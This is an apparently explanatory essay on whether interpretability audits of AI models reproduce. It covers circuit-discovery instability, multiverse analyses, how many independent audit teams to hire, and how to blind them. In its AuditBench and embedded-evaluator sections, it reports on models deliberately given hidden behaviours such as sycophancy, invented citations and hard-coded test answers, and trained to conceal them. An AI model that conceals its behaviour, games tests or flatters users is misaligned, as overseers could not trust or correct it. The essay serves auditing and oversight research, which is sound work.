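A circuit can change when the analyst draws new prompts, even if the rest of the procedure stays fixed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result, and measure how much it varies. For exact edge scores in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was typically about half the mean, so an edge that matters a great deal for one sentence may matter much less for the next. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

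They then compared whole circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. For each model and task, they made 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random from the original set with replacement, so some prompts repeat and others are left out. The mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

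The circuits were more stable when the researchers generated fresh datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80) than under bootstrap resampling. A bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct prompts than the original, so it mimics having less data, which may be why resampling disturbs the circuits more. The overall averages understate the gap between resampling and paraphrasing, because the paraphrasing experiment left out the verb task. Across the five combinations of model and task that all three experiments covered, the averages are 0.43 for resampling, 0.75 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for paraphrasing.

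Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their own eight combinations, only GPT-2 small on the verb task meets this threshold, and the circuit there was a single edge.

Some of the unstable circuits also matched the full model poorly. On indirect object identification, the resampled circuits for the two Llama models gave a different answer from the full model on about two-thirds of the prompts. A careful team would probably reject such a circuit, so its instability is weak evidence of what teams would report. But in GPT-2 small, the circuits differed from the full model on only 11% of prompts, and their mean Jaccard index was still 0.67.

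Changing the method sometimes had a much larger effect. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on the same data with the instruction-tuned version of Llama. On the year task, two of them differed only in how they aggregated scores and which activations they substituted. They produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared three edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was preferable on that measure. On indirect object identification, circuits of nine and six edges shared one edge, for an index of 0.071.

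These circuits are so small that adding or removing one edge changes the index a lot. Some changes of method made little difference. On the verb task, four related configurations all had an index above 0.80 with the most typical circuit. When the researchers varied several settings at once for the year task in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits. About half of those appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits, and only a handful in more than 80%. The configurations all excluded the vast majority of edges and mostly shared a small core, but they differed on the hundreds of other edges.

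Very different circuits can perform a task equally well. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two subgraphs of GPT-2 that each chose the right name every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96. The search algorithm penalised overlap with earlier solutions, so the experiment shows that such alternatives exist but doesn't measure how often independent analysts would find them. Circuits that overlap heavily can also perform differently. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes an automatically discovered circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the published circuit for indirect object identification but had a faithfulness of 0%.

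Better tools can remove some of this instability. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) modified the gradient method to give more weight to steps in which the activation moves further. They ran it on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The resulting circuits overlapped at least as much as those from the standard method, and often more.

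Even with better scoring, Wu and colleagues found that circuits depended on the wording of the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates for the verb task fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no edges with those for the other. This conflicts less than it seems to with the figure of 0.80 for paraphrasing, because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between templates. In the company's investigation of its model's refusals, a team could study one style of customer message and find a real circuit that plays little part when customers phrase their requests differently.

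### A multiverse of 15,840 analyses

The person commissioning an audit usually reads a sentence describing a circuit rather than a list of its edges, and that sentence might stay the same even when the edges change. Mahale (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity*, using indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Before the main run, Mahale registered a plan that combined seven discovery algorithms, seven ways of replacing activations, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt formats and five random samples of prompts. Every setting came from a published implementation.

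Two of the seven replacement methods make no use of corrupted prompts, so there were 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of method and prompt instead of 28. One discovery algorithm crashed every time. That left

6 × 22 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 15,840 analyses.

For 8,279 of these analyses, the rule for setting the circuit's size accepted no circuit. The other 7,561 each produced a claim. Nearly all the analyses that used comprehensiveness as their metric (how much the behaviour degrades without the circuit) produced a claim, but only 22% of those that used sufficiency (how well the circuit performs alone) did. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%, and the results partly reflect which analyses produced claims.

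A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. There were nine different statements, with these shares:

| Main location | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

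The flip rate summarises such a table in one number. If *n* is the number of analyses that gave a particular claim and *N* is the total number of analyses, then

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1),

where the sum runs over all the claims. The part after the minus sign is the chance that two different analyses match. The modal share is the largest *n* divided by *N*.

In Mahale's grid, the flip rate was 0.73, out of a maximum of about 0.89 for nine possible claims, and the modal share was 0.41. The two most common claims contradict each other. One attributes the behaviour to a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers, and the other to a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers. An auditor who ran only one of these analyses could have reported either claim in good faith.

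Standardising any single setting did too little to make the conclusions agree. When Mahale compared only analyses with the same metric, the flip rate fell to 0.59. Fixing any other single choice lowered it by about 0.03 or less. The choice of metric influenced the claims most but explained less than 1% of the variation in circuit size. Most of that variation came from how the analysis replaced activations, so a commissioner who standardised only the replacement method would have done little to make the conclusions agree.

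Circuit size itself mattered more. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and reduced the claim to the layer region, the average flip rate fell to 0.27. This average includes circuits with 5,000 or more edges, which all produced the same claim, probably because a circuit that large includes nearly every component and leaves only one possible claim. For smaller circuits, which are the ones an auditor could hope to explain, the flip rate at a given size was between 0.34 and 0.58.

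The discovered circuits still did better than chance. Mahale put random circuits of the same sizes through the same program, and their flip rate was 0.42, compared with 0.27 for the discovered circuits. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, however, the random circuits had the lower flip rate, because at that size they touch almost every part of the network and so nearly always yield the same claim.

Mahale also reports that the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges. This figure overstates the disagreement, because circuits of very different sizes cannot share a large percentage of their edges. In about 18% of all pairs, one circuit had 10 edges and the other 10,000, so their Jaccard index could not have exceeded 0.001. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. However, Mahale's circuits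 agreed on individual prompts barely more than chance would predict.

### What the grid implies for five teams

Suppose that five teams each picked one of the 7,561 surviving analyses at random. The chance that all five would make a given claim is that claim's share to the fifth power, and adding these up gives the chance of unanimity:

0.411⁵ + 0.285⁵ + 0.087⁵ + … ≈ 0.0117 + 0.0019 + 0.0000 + … ≈ 0.014

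All five teams would agree about 1.4% of the time, while three teams would agree 9% of the time and two teams 27%. If the teams had to name only the layer region, all five would still agree only 4% of the time. For comparison, in the study by Aczel and colleagues, every reanalyst confirmed the original conclusion for 34% of the published claims, but those analysts had the original article and fewer conclusions to choose from.

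The grid gives every setting equal weight, but real teams would probably favour some settings, because researchers tend to do what others in their field do. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven well-known studies and found that six replaced activations with values from another prompt, though no two used the same method overall. If shared habits led 80% of teams to the same claim, all five teams in an audit would make it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That agreement would make the report look more reliable without making it more likely to be correct.

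Unlike the grid, teams can also use judgement to discard a circuit that performs badly, try several settings before choosing an answer, and follow up on odd results by hand. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, patching one head at a time missed some of the heads most directly responsible for producing the right name. The original researchers had found those heads through extensive manual inspection and a more precise kind of patching. Such work might make teams' results more similar, though each team would also have to decide when to stop looking.

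But teams differ in ways the grid leaves out. All of Mahale's analyses used the same software library and answered the same question, and one program worded all the claims. Human analysts could interpret the question differently, make coding errors, describe similar circuits in incompatible terms, or not look for a circuit at all.

Using a sparse autoencoder adds another source of variation, because its training starts from random values that depend on an arbitrary number called a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. According to Barez and colleagues, frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur across seeds, while rare or context-specific ones vary much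 more. This is a problem for an audit, which may well be looking for something rare.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that extra training did not remove the differences between features learned from different seeds. In autoencoders trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, few features recurred across seeds, yet automatically written descriptions of the features could score well at predicting when they would activate. Two teams could therefore each present plausible features that the other team's autoencoder does not contain. If both teams downloaded the same published autoencoder, this disagreement would disappear, but only because they were using the same features, and both would miss whatever that autoencoder had missed.

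It is also unclear how well the figures apply to the models that companies want to audit. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and completing a sentence with the right name is much simpler than deciding whether to refuse a request. Mahale notes that larger models have more places where a circuit could be, but doesn't predict whether the flip rate would rise or fall. Mahale planned to repeat the study on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper appeared. Méloux and colleagues found less stable circuits in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which suggests the problem may grow with scale. But the Llama circuits were often poor, so a better discovery method might narrow the gap. The 1.4% is best treated as a warning that unanimity can be rare even when every analysis is defensible.

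### Attempts to make circuits more stable

One response to this instability is to rerun the discovery algorithm many times and keep only the parts of the circuit that recur. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this and adds a mathematical guarantee. Each of its 1,000 runs randomly deletes prompts, each with probability *p*, and applies an ordinary discovery algorithm to the rest. The procedure keeps components that appear in more than a set fraction *τ* of the runs and rules out those absent from more than that fraction. It classes the rest as undecided and also leaves them out of the circuit.

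The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, a decision to keep or rule out a component will not change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to *r* prompts, where

*r* = ln(1.5 − *τ*) / ln *p*, rounded down.

This comes to 1.17 with *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, Anani and colleagues' default settings for image models, so the guarantee covers a single changed prompt. They report guarantees for up to 59 changes, but with the same *τ* that requires deleting 99% of the prompts in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

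The certified circuits were also smaller than ordinary ones, with no loss of accuracy. In GPT-2 small, they had 58% fewer edges on indirect object identification and 75% fewer on the year task. Reusing earlier computations kept the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single discovery run.

Certifying circuits would do less to make several teams agree. Two teams could each produce a certified circuit and still contradict each other, because the guarantee covers changes to the prompts but not to the metric, the scoring method or the way of replacing activations. In Mahale's grid, fixing the random sample of prompts lowered the flip rate by less than 0.001, while fixing the metric lowered it by 0.14.

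*The Parliament in the Model* addresses the analyst's choices more directly by running circuit discovery with different scoring methods, sets of examples and thresholds, then keeping the edges that appear in more than half of the configurations. The resulting circuit depends less on any one setting, but it still depends on which configurations the analyst included. If most of them share a flaw, an edge that exists only because of that flaw can end up in the circuit.

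## Deciding whether to use several teams, and how many

When a single team reruns its analysis under many settings, every run relies on the same people, code and assumptions. Adding a second team can address this, but it can also double the cost of an audit. The money might do more good if it paid for the first team to work longer, or for the second team to examine something else.

### What extra teams add and what they cost

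In an open search, extra teams can find problems that the first team missed. When the teams judge a stated claim, comparing their verdicts shows whether the result depends on who did the analysis, and a few teams are often enough. In the football study, the chance that randomly drawn teams would disagree was 44% with two teams, 67% with three and 87% with five.

Five teams can reveal a split, but they can't measure it well. If 69% of all competent teams would give one answer, as in that study, the share among five hired teams has a standard error of

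√(0.69 × 0.31 / 5) ≈ 0.21.

A four-to-one result is therefore compatible with either near-unanimity or an even split in the wider field. Cutting the standard error to 0.10 would take about 21 teams.

Using several teams also makes it harder for one party to get the answer it prefers, because a developer can find one sympathetic auditor more easily than three. This protection weakens if all the teams depend on the developer for their income. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

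The most visible drawback of using several teams is the labour required. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months for one team. Suitable people are also scarce. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how evaluations of frontier models can go wrong and who hold no equity in the company (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

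Every extra team also gives more people access to secrets. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. OpenAI must approve each person the nonprofit lab Transluce sends to its offices, and supplies the devices and workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This problem mostly disappears when a model's weights are public.

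With a fixed budget, more teams means less time for each. Suppose the commissioner can pay for twelve weeks of work, and any team needs two weeks to set up its tools and learn the model. One team would get ten productive weeks, while three teams would get two each, or six in total. Splitting the budget can still be worthwhile if the single team would have got stuck on a wrong idea, because its ninth and tenth weeks would then add little, while a new team would start without that idea.

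More teams also produce more false alarms. If each team has a 10% chance of reporting a problem that isn't there, the chance that at least one of five teams does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Someone then has to investigate the report, probably with help from the developer's staff.

### The chance of finding a problem

A team's detection probability, *p*, is the chance that it finds a given problem that is really there. It misses the problem with probability 1 − *p*. If *k* teams have the same detection probability and work independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one team finds it is therefore

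1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Detection probability of one team | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams | Teams needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 27% | 41% | 29 |
| 30% | 51% | 66% | 83% | 9 |
| 60% | 84% | 94% | 99% | 4 |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2 |

In a real audit nobody knows *p*, because nobody knows what the teams have missed, but researchers can measure it on models with planted behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it. They then made two versions of each of these 28 models, using different methods to train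 them not to admit the behaviour, one of which worked better than the other.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. By default, it could only chat with the target model and set the target model's general instructions. Other versions had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to reduce its findings to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model compared the guesses with the actual behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

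This scoring is lenient. A human team that gave its client ten suspected problems, nine of them wrong, would leave the client with most of the work of identifying the real one. Some "wrong" guesses might also describe real quirks that the original Llama model already had and that Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove. The success rates are best read as the chance that an auditor's list includes the right idea.

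The agent made 16 runs on each model with each set of tools, so each set had 64 runs per behaviour. Overall, the default agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs, but its success depended heavily on the behaviour. Some models withheld information from users who might harm animals, and the agent identified this in 60 of 64 runs. Others agreed with users who were wrong, and it identified that in only 17 of 64.

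The average success rate for these two behaviours is 60%. Putting that average into the formula suggests that three runs would find a behaviour 94% of the time. But a model has one behaviour or the other, so the calculation has to treat them separately:

1 − (4/64)³ ≈ 0.9998 for withholding information,

1 − (47/64)³ ≈ 0.60 for agreeing with users.

The true average is 80%. The second and third runs add almost nothing on the easy behaviour, where the first run usually succeeds, and the hard behaviour is as hard for them as it was for the first. This happens whenever problems differ in difficulty, so a commissioner who knows only a team's average success rate will expect too much from hiring more teams like it.

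Even 80% could be too high, because each figure out of 64 combines results from four models with different training. Suppose 16 of the 17 successes on the hard behaviour came from one model and the seventeenth from another. Three runs would then find that behaviour 29% of the time on average, and the figure for both behaviours together would fall to about 65%.

### Different methods

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that had already put each model through a large set of test conversations. With these transcripts the agent identified the excessive agreement in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it identified the withholding of information in only 37 instead of 60, and its success rate across all 14 behaviours fell to 30.9%. By that measure Petri made the agent worse. It could still be a good choice for a second run:

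| Two runs | Withholding information | Agreeing with users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both default | 99.6% | 46% | 73% |
| One default, one with Petri | 97% | 74% | 85% |
| Both with Petri | 82% | 87% | 85% |

These figures assume that two runs on the same behaviour succeed or fail independently. They also come from two behaviours that the paper picked out because the tools performed so differently on them, so the gain would probably be smaller for other behaviours. Two runs with Petri do about as well on average as one run with each tool, because Petri suits the harder behaviour. The reason to mix methods is that a commissioner doesn't know which kind of problem a model has, and the mixed pair avoids the worst result in both columns.

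The choice of method sometimes matters far more than the number of runs. One of the models expressed scepticism about proposals to regulate AI. The default agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs, but in 14 of 16 when it had an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. At those rates, a single run with the oracle would find the behaviour about 88% of the time, compared with about 48% for ten default runs.

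The highest overall success rate, 58%, came from a tool that wrote many varied openings of texts and had the target model continue them. The tools that need access to a model's internals did less well, which matters to anyone planning an audit made up entirely of interpretability teams. On the hardest group of models, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than plain chatting and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points, so neither more teams nor more varied teams would have helped much there.

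### Errors that teams share

Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by having several programmers write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. The method assumed that the versions would fail independently, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more than independence would predict. Programmers working separately had made equivalent mistakes on the harder parts of the problem.

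Interpretability teams may make the same errors because they download the same sparse autoencoder, learn from the same papers, or rely on the same briefing from the developer. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The default agent rarely noticed, and none of the tools that inspect or alter the model's internals helped. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. Five teams that used only the tools for inspecting or altering internals could easily have all reported that nothing was wrong.

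Teams can also share false alarms. One of the tools steered the target model towards honesty, and the steered models often produced false confessions of misalignment. Agents with this tool followed up the false confessions and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs. If two teams had used the tool, each might have taken the other's report as confirmation.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much shared error costs. Suppose that *k* teams each estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and any two teams' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the teams' average is then

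σ² × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] / *k*.

With fully independent teams it would be σ² divided by the number of teams. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of teams,

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

Five teams with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 5/2.2, or about 2.3, independent teams. Ten such teams are equivalent to 2.7, and adding more can never raise the effective number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Reducing the correlation among the original five to 0.15 would raise their effective number to 3.1, a larger gain than doubling the number of teams.

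The AuditBench figures give an idea of how large the correlation can be. If one default run fails, the behaviour is probably the hard one, so the next default run will probably fail too. Across the two behaviours, the correlation equals the variance of the success rates divided by *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is their average:

ρ = 0.113 / 0.240 ≈ 0.47.

Three default runs are therefore worth about 1.5 independent ones. The correlation between a default run and a run with Petri is −0.04, practically zero. This effective number is only a rough guide for an open search, because the formula describes averages and a search needs just one success. Two behaviours are also far too few to estimate a correlation that would hold for other audits.

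### One team with a declared multiverse

The strongest alternative to several teams is one team that runs a multiverse analysis. This approach requires one contract and gives only one group access to the model. It can also trace disagreement between results to particular choices, as Mahale's grid did with the choice of metric.

A multiverse can also show much of what a crowd would show if the question is precise. The two sociologists who reran the football analysis with a fixed question got almost the same share of significant results as the 29 teams, although they could learn from the teams' analyses.

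But a multiverse repeats any mistake that all its analyses share. If the developer writes the list of choices, even several thousand analyses offer no protection against the developer's preferred answer. A multiverse is also a poor substitute for an open search, where the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis. When agents audited models that cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, a sparse autoencoder produced features about the format of competition problems, but the agents still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

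A single team could instead apply several methods, which would avoid a second contract, but one method may partly displace the other and reduce the benefit of a mixed pair. This happened with the agent that had the Petri transcripts. It could still chat with the model exactly as the default agent did, yet the runs that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of those runs used their questions to test ideas that came from Petri. Human analysts may be harder to distract than a small language model. To be safer, a team could finish and write up its work with one method before starting the next, or give the two methods to different members who don't confer.

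### How developers use outside teams

According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organisations agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's work from inside the company, each with its own scope. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Transluce will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

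Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scopes of the other two. The nonprofit METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own tests may have missed, and expects to assess OpenAI's monitoring systems afterwards. Goodfire will analyse models' internals to help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

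Some of these topics overlap. Apollo Research and METR will both look for signs of misalignment in training, and Apollo Research and Transluce will both deal with tests for deception. But under the published scopes, no two teams have the same question about the same model. Goodfire is the only one of the four whose stated task is to analyse internals, and no other assessor has agreed to check its findings about which mechanisms cause a behaviour.

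In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like" access. It also uses Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio as evaluators. METR first asked how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. This is a good case for a second team, because outsiders who can't see the evidence can't find out whether another analyst would have read it differently.

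Other arrangements follow the same pattern. *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how OpenAI spread GPT-5's outside assessments across different risks, including cyberattacks, laboratory biology and scheming. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed several companies in one exercise. Examples of several teams with the same task come mostly from research. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that four human teams once investigated the same model, which researchers had given a hidden objective.

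There is a good argument for giving each team a different question. Suppose two questions are equally hard and equally likely to involve a problem. If there is a problem, the first team on either question finds it with probability *p*. A second team on the same question adds only *p*(1 − *p*), because it helps only when the first team has missed the problem. Assigning both teams to one question is therefore worthwhile only if that question is more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as important as the other. This threshold is 2.5 times when *p* is 60%, and ten times when *p* is 90%.

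This argument covers only the number of problems found and leaves out the value of learning that a verdict depends on the analyst. That value is greater when a company cites the verdict as a reason to release a model. The argument also holds only if the teams' reports can reveal what the developer overlooked. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem free to talk to employees, who can tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. As long as the developer controls what every team sees, hiring more teams won't remove the developer's blind spots.

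### Choosing the number

In an open search, the commissioner can compare the cost of one more team with what it is likely to save. If *q* is the chance that the model has a serious problem and *L* is the loss from missing it, then adding a team to *k* existing ones is worth

*q* × *L* × *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose *q* is 20%, *L* is $5 million and a team costs $100,000. With a detection probability of 30%, the first team is worth $300,000, the second $210,000, the third $147,000 and the fourth $103,000. The fifth is worth only $72,000, so the commissioner should stop at four. With a detection probability of 90%, the first team is worth $900,000 and the second only $90,000, so one is enough. At 5%, even the first team is worth only $50,000, so the money would be better spent on improving the tools.

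Extra teams therefore help most on moderately difficult problems. Correlated errors and the need to check false alarms both lower the best number of teams, so four is on the high side even in the first case. The inputs are guesses in any real audit, but a trial on a model with a planted behaviour can at least show whether *p* is closer to 5% or to 90%.

One team makes sense when a wrong answer would be easy to reverse, or when the question is so precise that a declared multiverse can cover most reasonable analyses. It may also be the only option if the model is too sensitive to share more widely. Two teams with different methods are a sensible minimum for an open search before a major release, and for any claim a developer will use to defend a decision publicly. At least one team should have no financial tie to the developer.

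A third team is worth paying for when the first two disagree and neither can show where the other went wrong. If the decision would be hard to undo and the commissioner has no time to hire in stages, they should start with three to five teams. Using more than five human teams rarely makes sense unless the aim is to measure the disagreement itself, although AI agents can make many more investigations affordable.

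The company with the puzzling refusals could start with two teams, one that traces the model's internals and one that mainly rewrites the prompts. Team A's signal for tests and Team C's explanation based on formal wording would then both come up in the first round. The company could save the rest of its budget and hire a third team only if the first two failed to settle which explanation was right.

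## Setting the question and blinding the teams

Hiring two teams gives the company two independent answers only if it controls what each team knows and when. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest advice on how to do this. The fifty methodologists who joined the project could comment on the draft, and 48 of them then rated its ten recommended practices. Every practice had a median rating of at least 8 out of 9. These ratings are fairly weak evidence that the practices work, because the raters had helped to revise them and were judging from experience. For blinding, there is also evidence from medicine and the courts.

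### Writing the question

"What inside the model causes the gap in refusals?" allows Teams A, B and C to give three reasonable answers that nobody can compare. A better question names the behaviour, the inputs, the level of explanation and the result that would prove an answer wrong:

> Sets 1 and 2 each contain 400 requests for help with the same kind of fraud. The model refuses 90% of Set 1 and 60% of Set 2. A refusal is any reply that gives no usable help under the attached scoring rules. Which one property of the Set 1 prompts accounts for at least half of this gap, and which attention heads, at most 20, carry its effect? Two tests will check the answer on 400 new prompts like those in Set 1. In the first, an editor changes only the named property in each prompt. In the second, the model runs on the original prompts, but the named heads' outputs are replaced with their outputs from the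 edited prompts. The answer is wrong if the model still refuses more than 75% of the prompts in either test.

Team A could no longer stop at finding an internal signal that tracks test-like prompts. It would also have to name the property that the signal responds to, such as placeholder names, and show that removing those names lowers refusals. Team C would likewise have to show that removing formal wording lowers refusals. If both teams named the same property but different attention heads, the company would see at once that they agree about the prompts but disagree about the mechanism.

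The number of new prompts also matters. Suppose an edit really lowers refusals only to 80%, so the answer should fail. It would still pass by luck about 13% of the time with 100 new prompts, but less than 1% of the time with 400.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of test on behaviours that nobody planted. When Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code, it misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After an AI investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The paper's benchmark counts a claim about such an edit as true if the edit shifts the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it shifts the rate by at most 15, and it leaves out everything in between. An audit could treat a similar middle band as undetermined,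 so that a difference of one percentage point never separates a right answer from a wrong one.

Making a question more precise has disadvantages. The 2021 guidance gives "Is happiness age-dependent?" as an example of a vague question, which a commissioner could sharpen by defining "young" and "happy". But Aczel and colleagues point out that a vaguer question reveals more of the ways researchers interpret it. They also warn that asking for results in a particular form can push analysts towards methods that easily produce that form. The limit of 20 attention heads has this problem because it favours teams that already study heads, so the company could also accept a single direction in one layer.

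Loaded words can also cause problems. In their later study of 100 published claims, Aczel and colleagues required each claim to be understandable, contain only one assertion and give the direction of the effect. They also cut rhetorical or ambiguous expressions, changing "dramatically increased" to "increased".

An easy way to find a badly worded question is to invent three answers and ask two outsiders which answers match each other and what result would refute each one. If the outsiders disagree, the question needs more work. Once the audit has started, the signs of a badly worded question are teams asking what a term means or a report that the commissioner cannot score.

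### Keeping the teams apart

A team that hears what another has found may look for the same thing and stop when it finds it. Breast screening offers direct evidence, because in many countries two specialists read each woman's mammogram and decide whether to recall her for more tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the screening of 1.12 million women in England. For about two-thirds of them, the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

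When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see the first reader's decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader did not recall her, the second reader did so about 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the decision. Second readers who could see the first decision seem to have copied it only when it was a recall.

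In England, other readers settle disagreements, so if the second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, the case can miss a useful check. With blinding, 22.1% of the recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% without it, and the programme caught almost the same share of all cancers. But blinding was not assigned at random. The first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, though they had no earlier decision to copy. Some of the difference may therefore come from the screening centres themselves.

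Cooper and colleagues also describe results from the Netherlands, where the programme recalled every woman on whom the two readers disagreed. Blinded reading caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for unblinded reading. With blinding, the recall rate rose from 2.9% to 3.3%, and false alarms rose from 2.2% to 2.6% of all women screened. This comparison is somewhat stronger than the English one because the Dutch readers switched between the two procedures every month.

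The benefit of blinding therefore depends on what happens after a disagreement. If the commissioner follows up every report of a problem, blinded teams should find more real problems but also raise more false alarms. If a referee settles disagreements first, the main gain may be fewer false alarms shared by two teams. The sizes of these effects in mammography won't carry over to audits, because a mammogram reader makes thousands of similar decisions a year, while an audit team may spend weeks on one model.

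Keeping the teams separate also slows them down, because they can't warn one another about a bug in a shared tool and each may lose days to it. Aczel and colleagues recommend giving every team the same information when one team asks a question. But if, for example, Team A asks whether the training data contained placeholder names and the company posts the question, the other teams learn what Team A suspects. Adding the fact to a general list of facts about the training data, without the question, is safer.

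Information can also leak in more ordinary ways. The second readers in England could look up the first decision in the paper notes, though they rarely had time. Audit teams may share an office, a storage folder or a contact at the developer who talks to more than one team. The commissioner can check for leaks by giving each team a different code name for the model. If Team A's code name appears in Team B's notes, the teams have not been kept separate.

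### Withholding the developer's explanation

If the company tells the teams that it thinks the model recognises tests, they will probably look for test recognition first. But such an explanation is difficult to withhold because it is often mixed with facts that the teams need.

Aczel and colleagues faced the same problem and chose to show analysts the original papers behind the 100 claims. Hiding the methods would have been hard because many papers mix theory, hypotheses and methods in the same passages, so cutting the methods could have removed something essential to the claim. They judged that risk to be worse than the risk that analysts would follow the original method, though they list possible anchoring on that method among the study's limitations.

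The company is in a better position because it writes its own briefing. It can give every team the facts at the start, including the model's prompt format, training stages and any known bugs, and hold back its explanation until the first reports are in. If a fact can't be separated from the explanation, the reasoning of Aczel and colleagues favours disclosing both, because a team that misunderstands the question produces nothing useful, while others can still test an answer that leans towards the developer's view.

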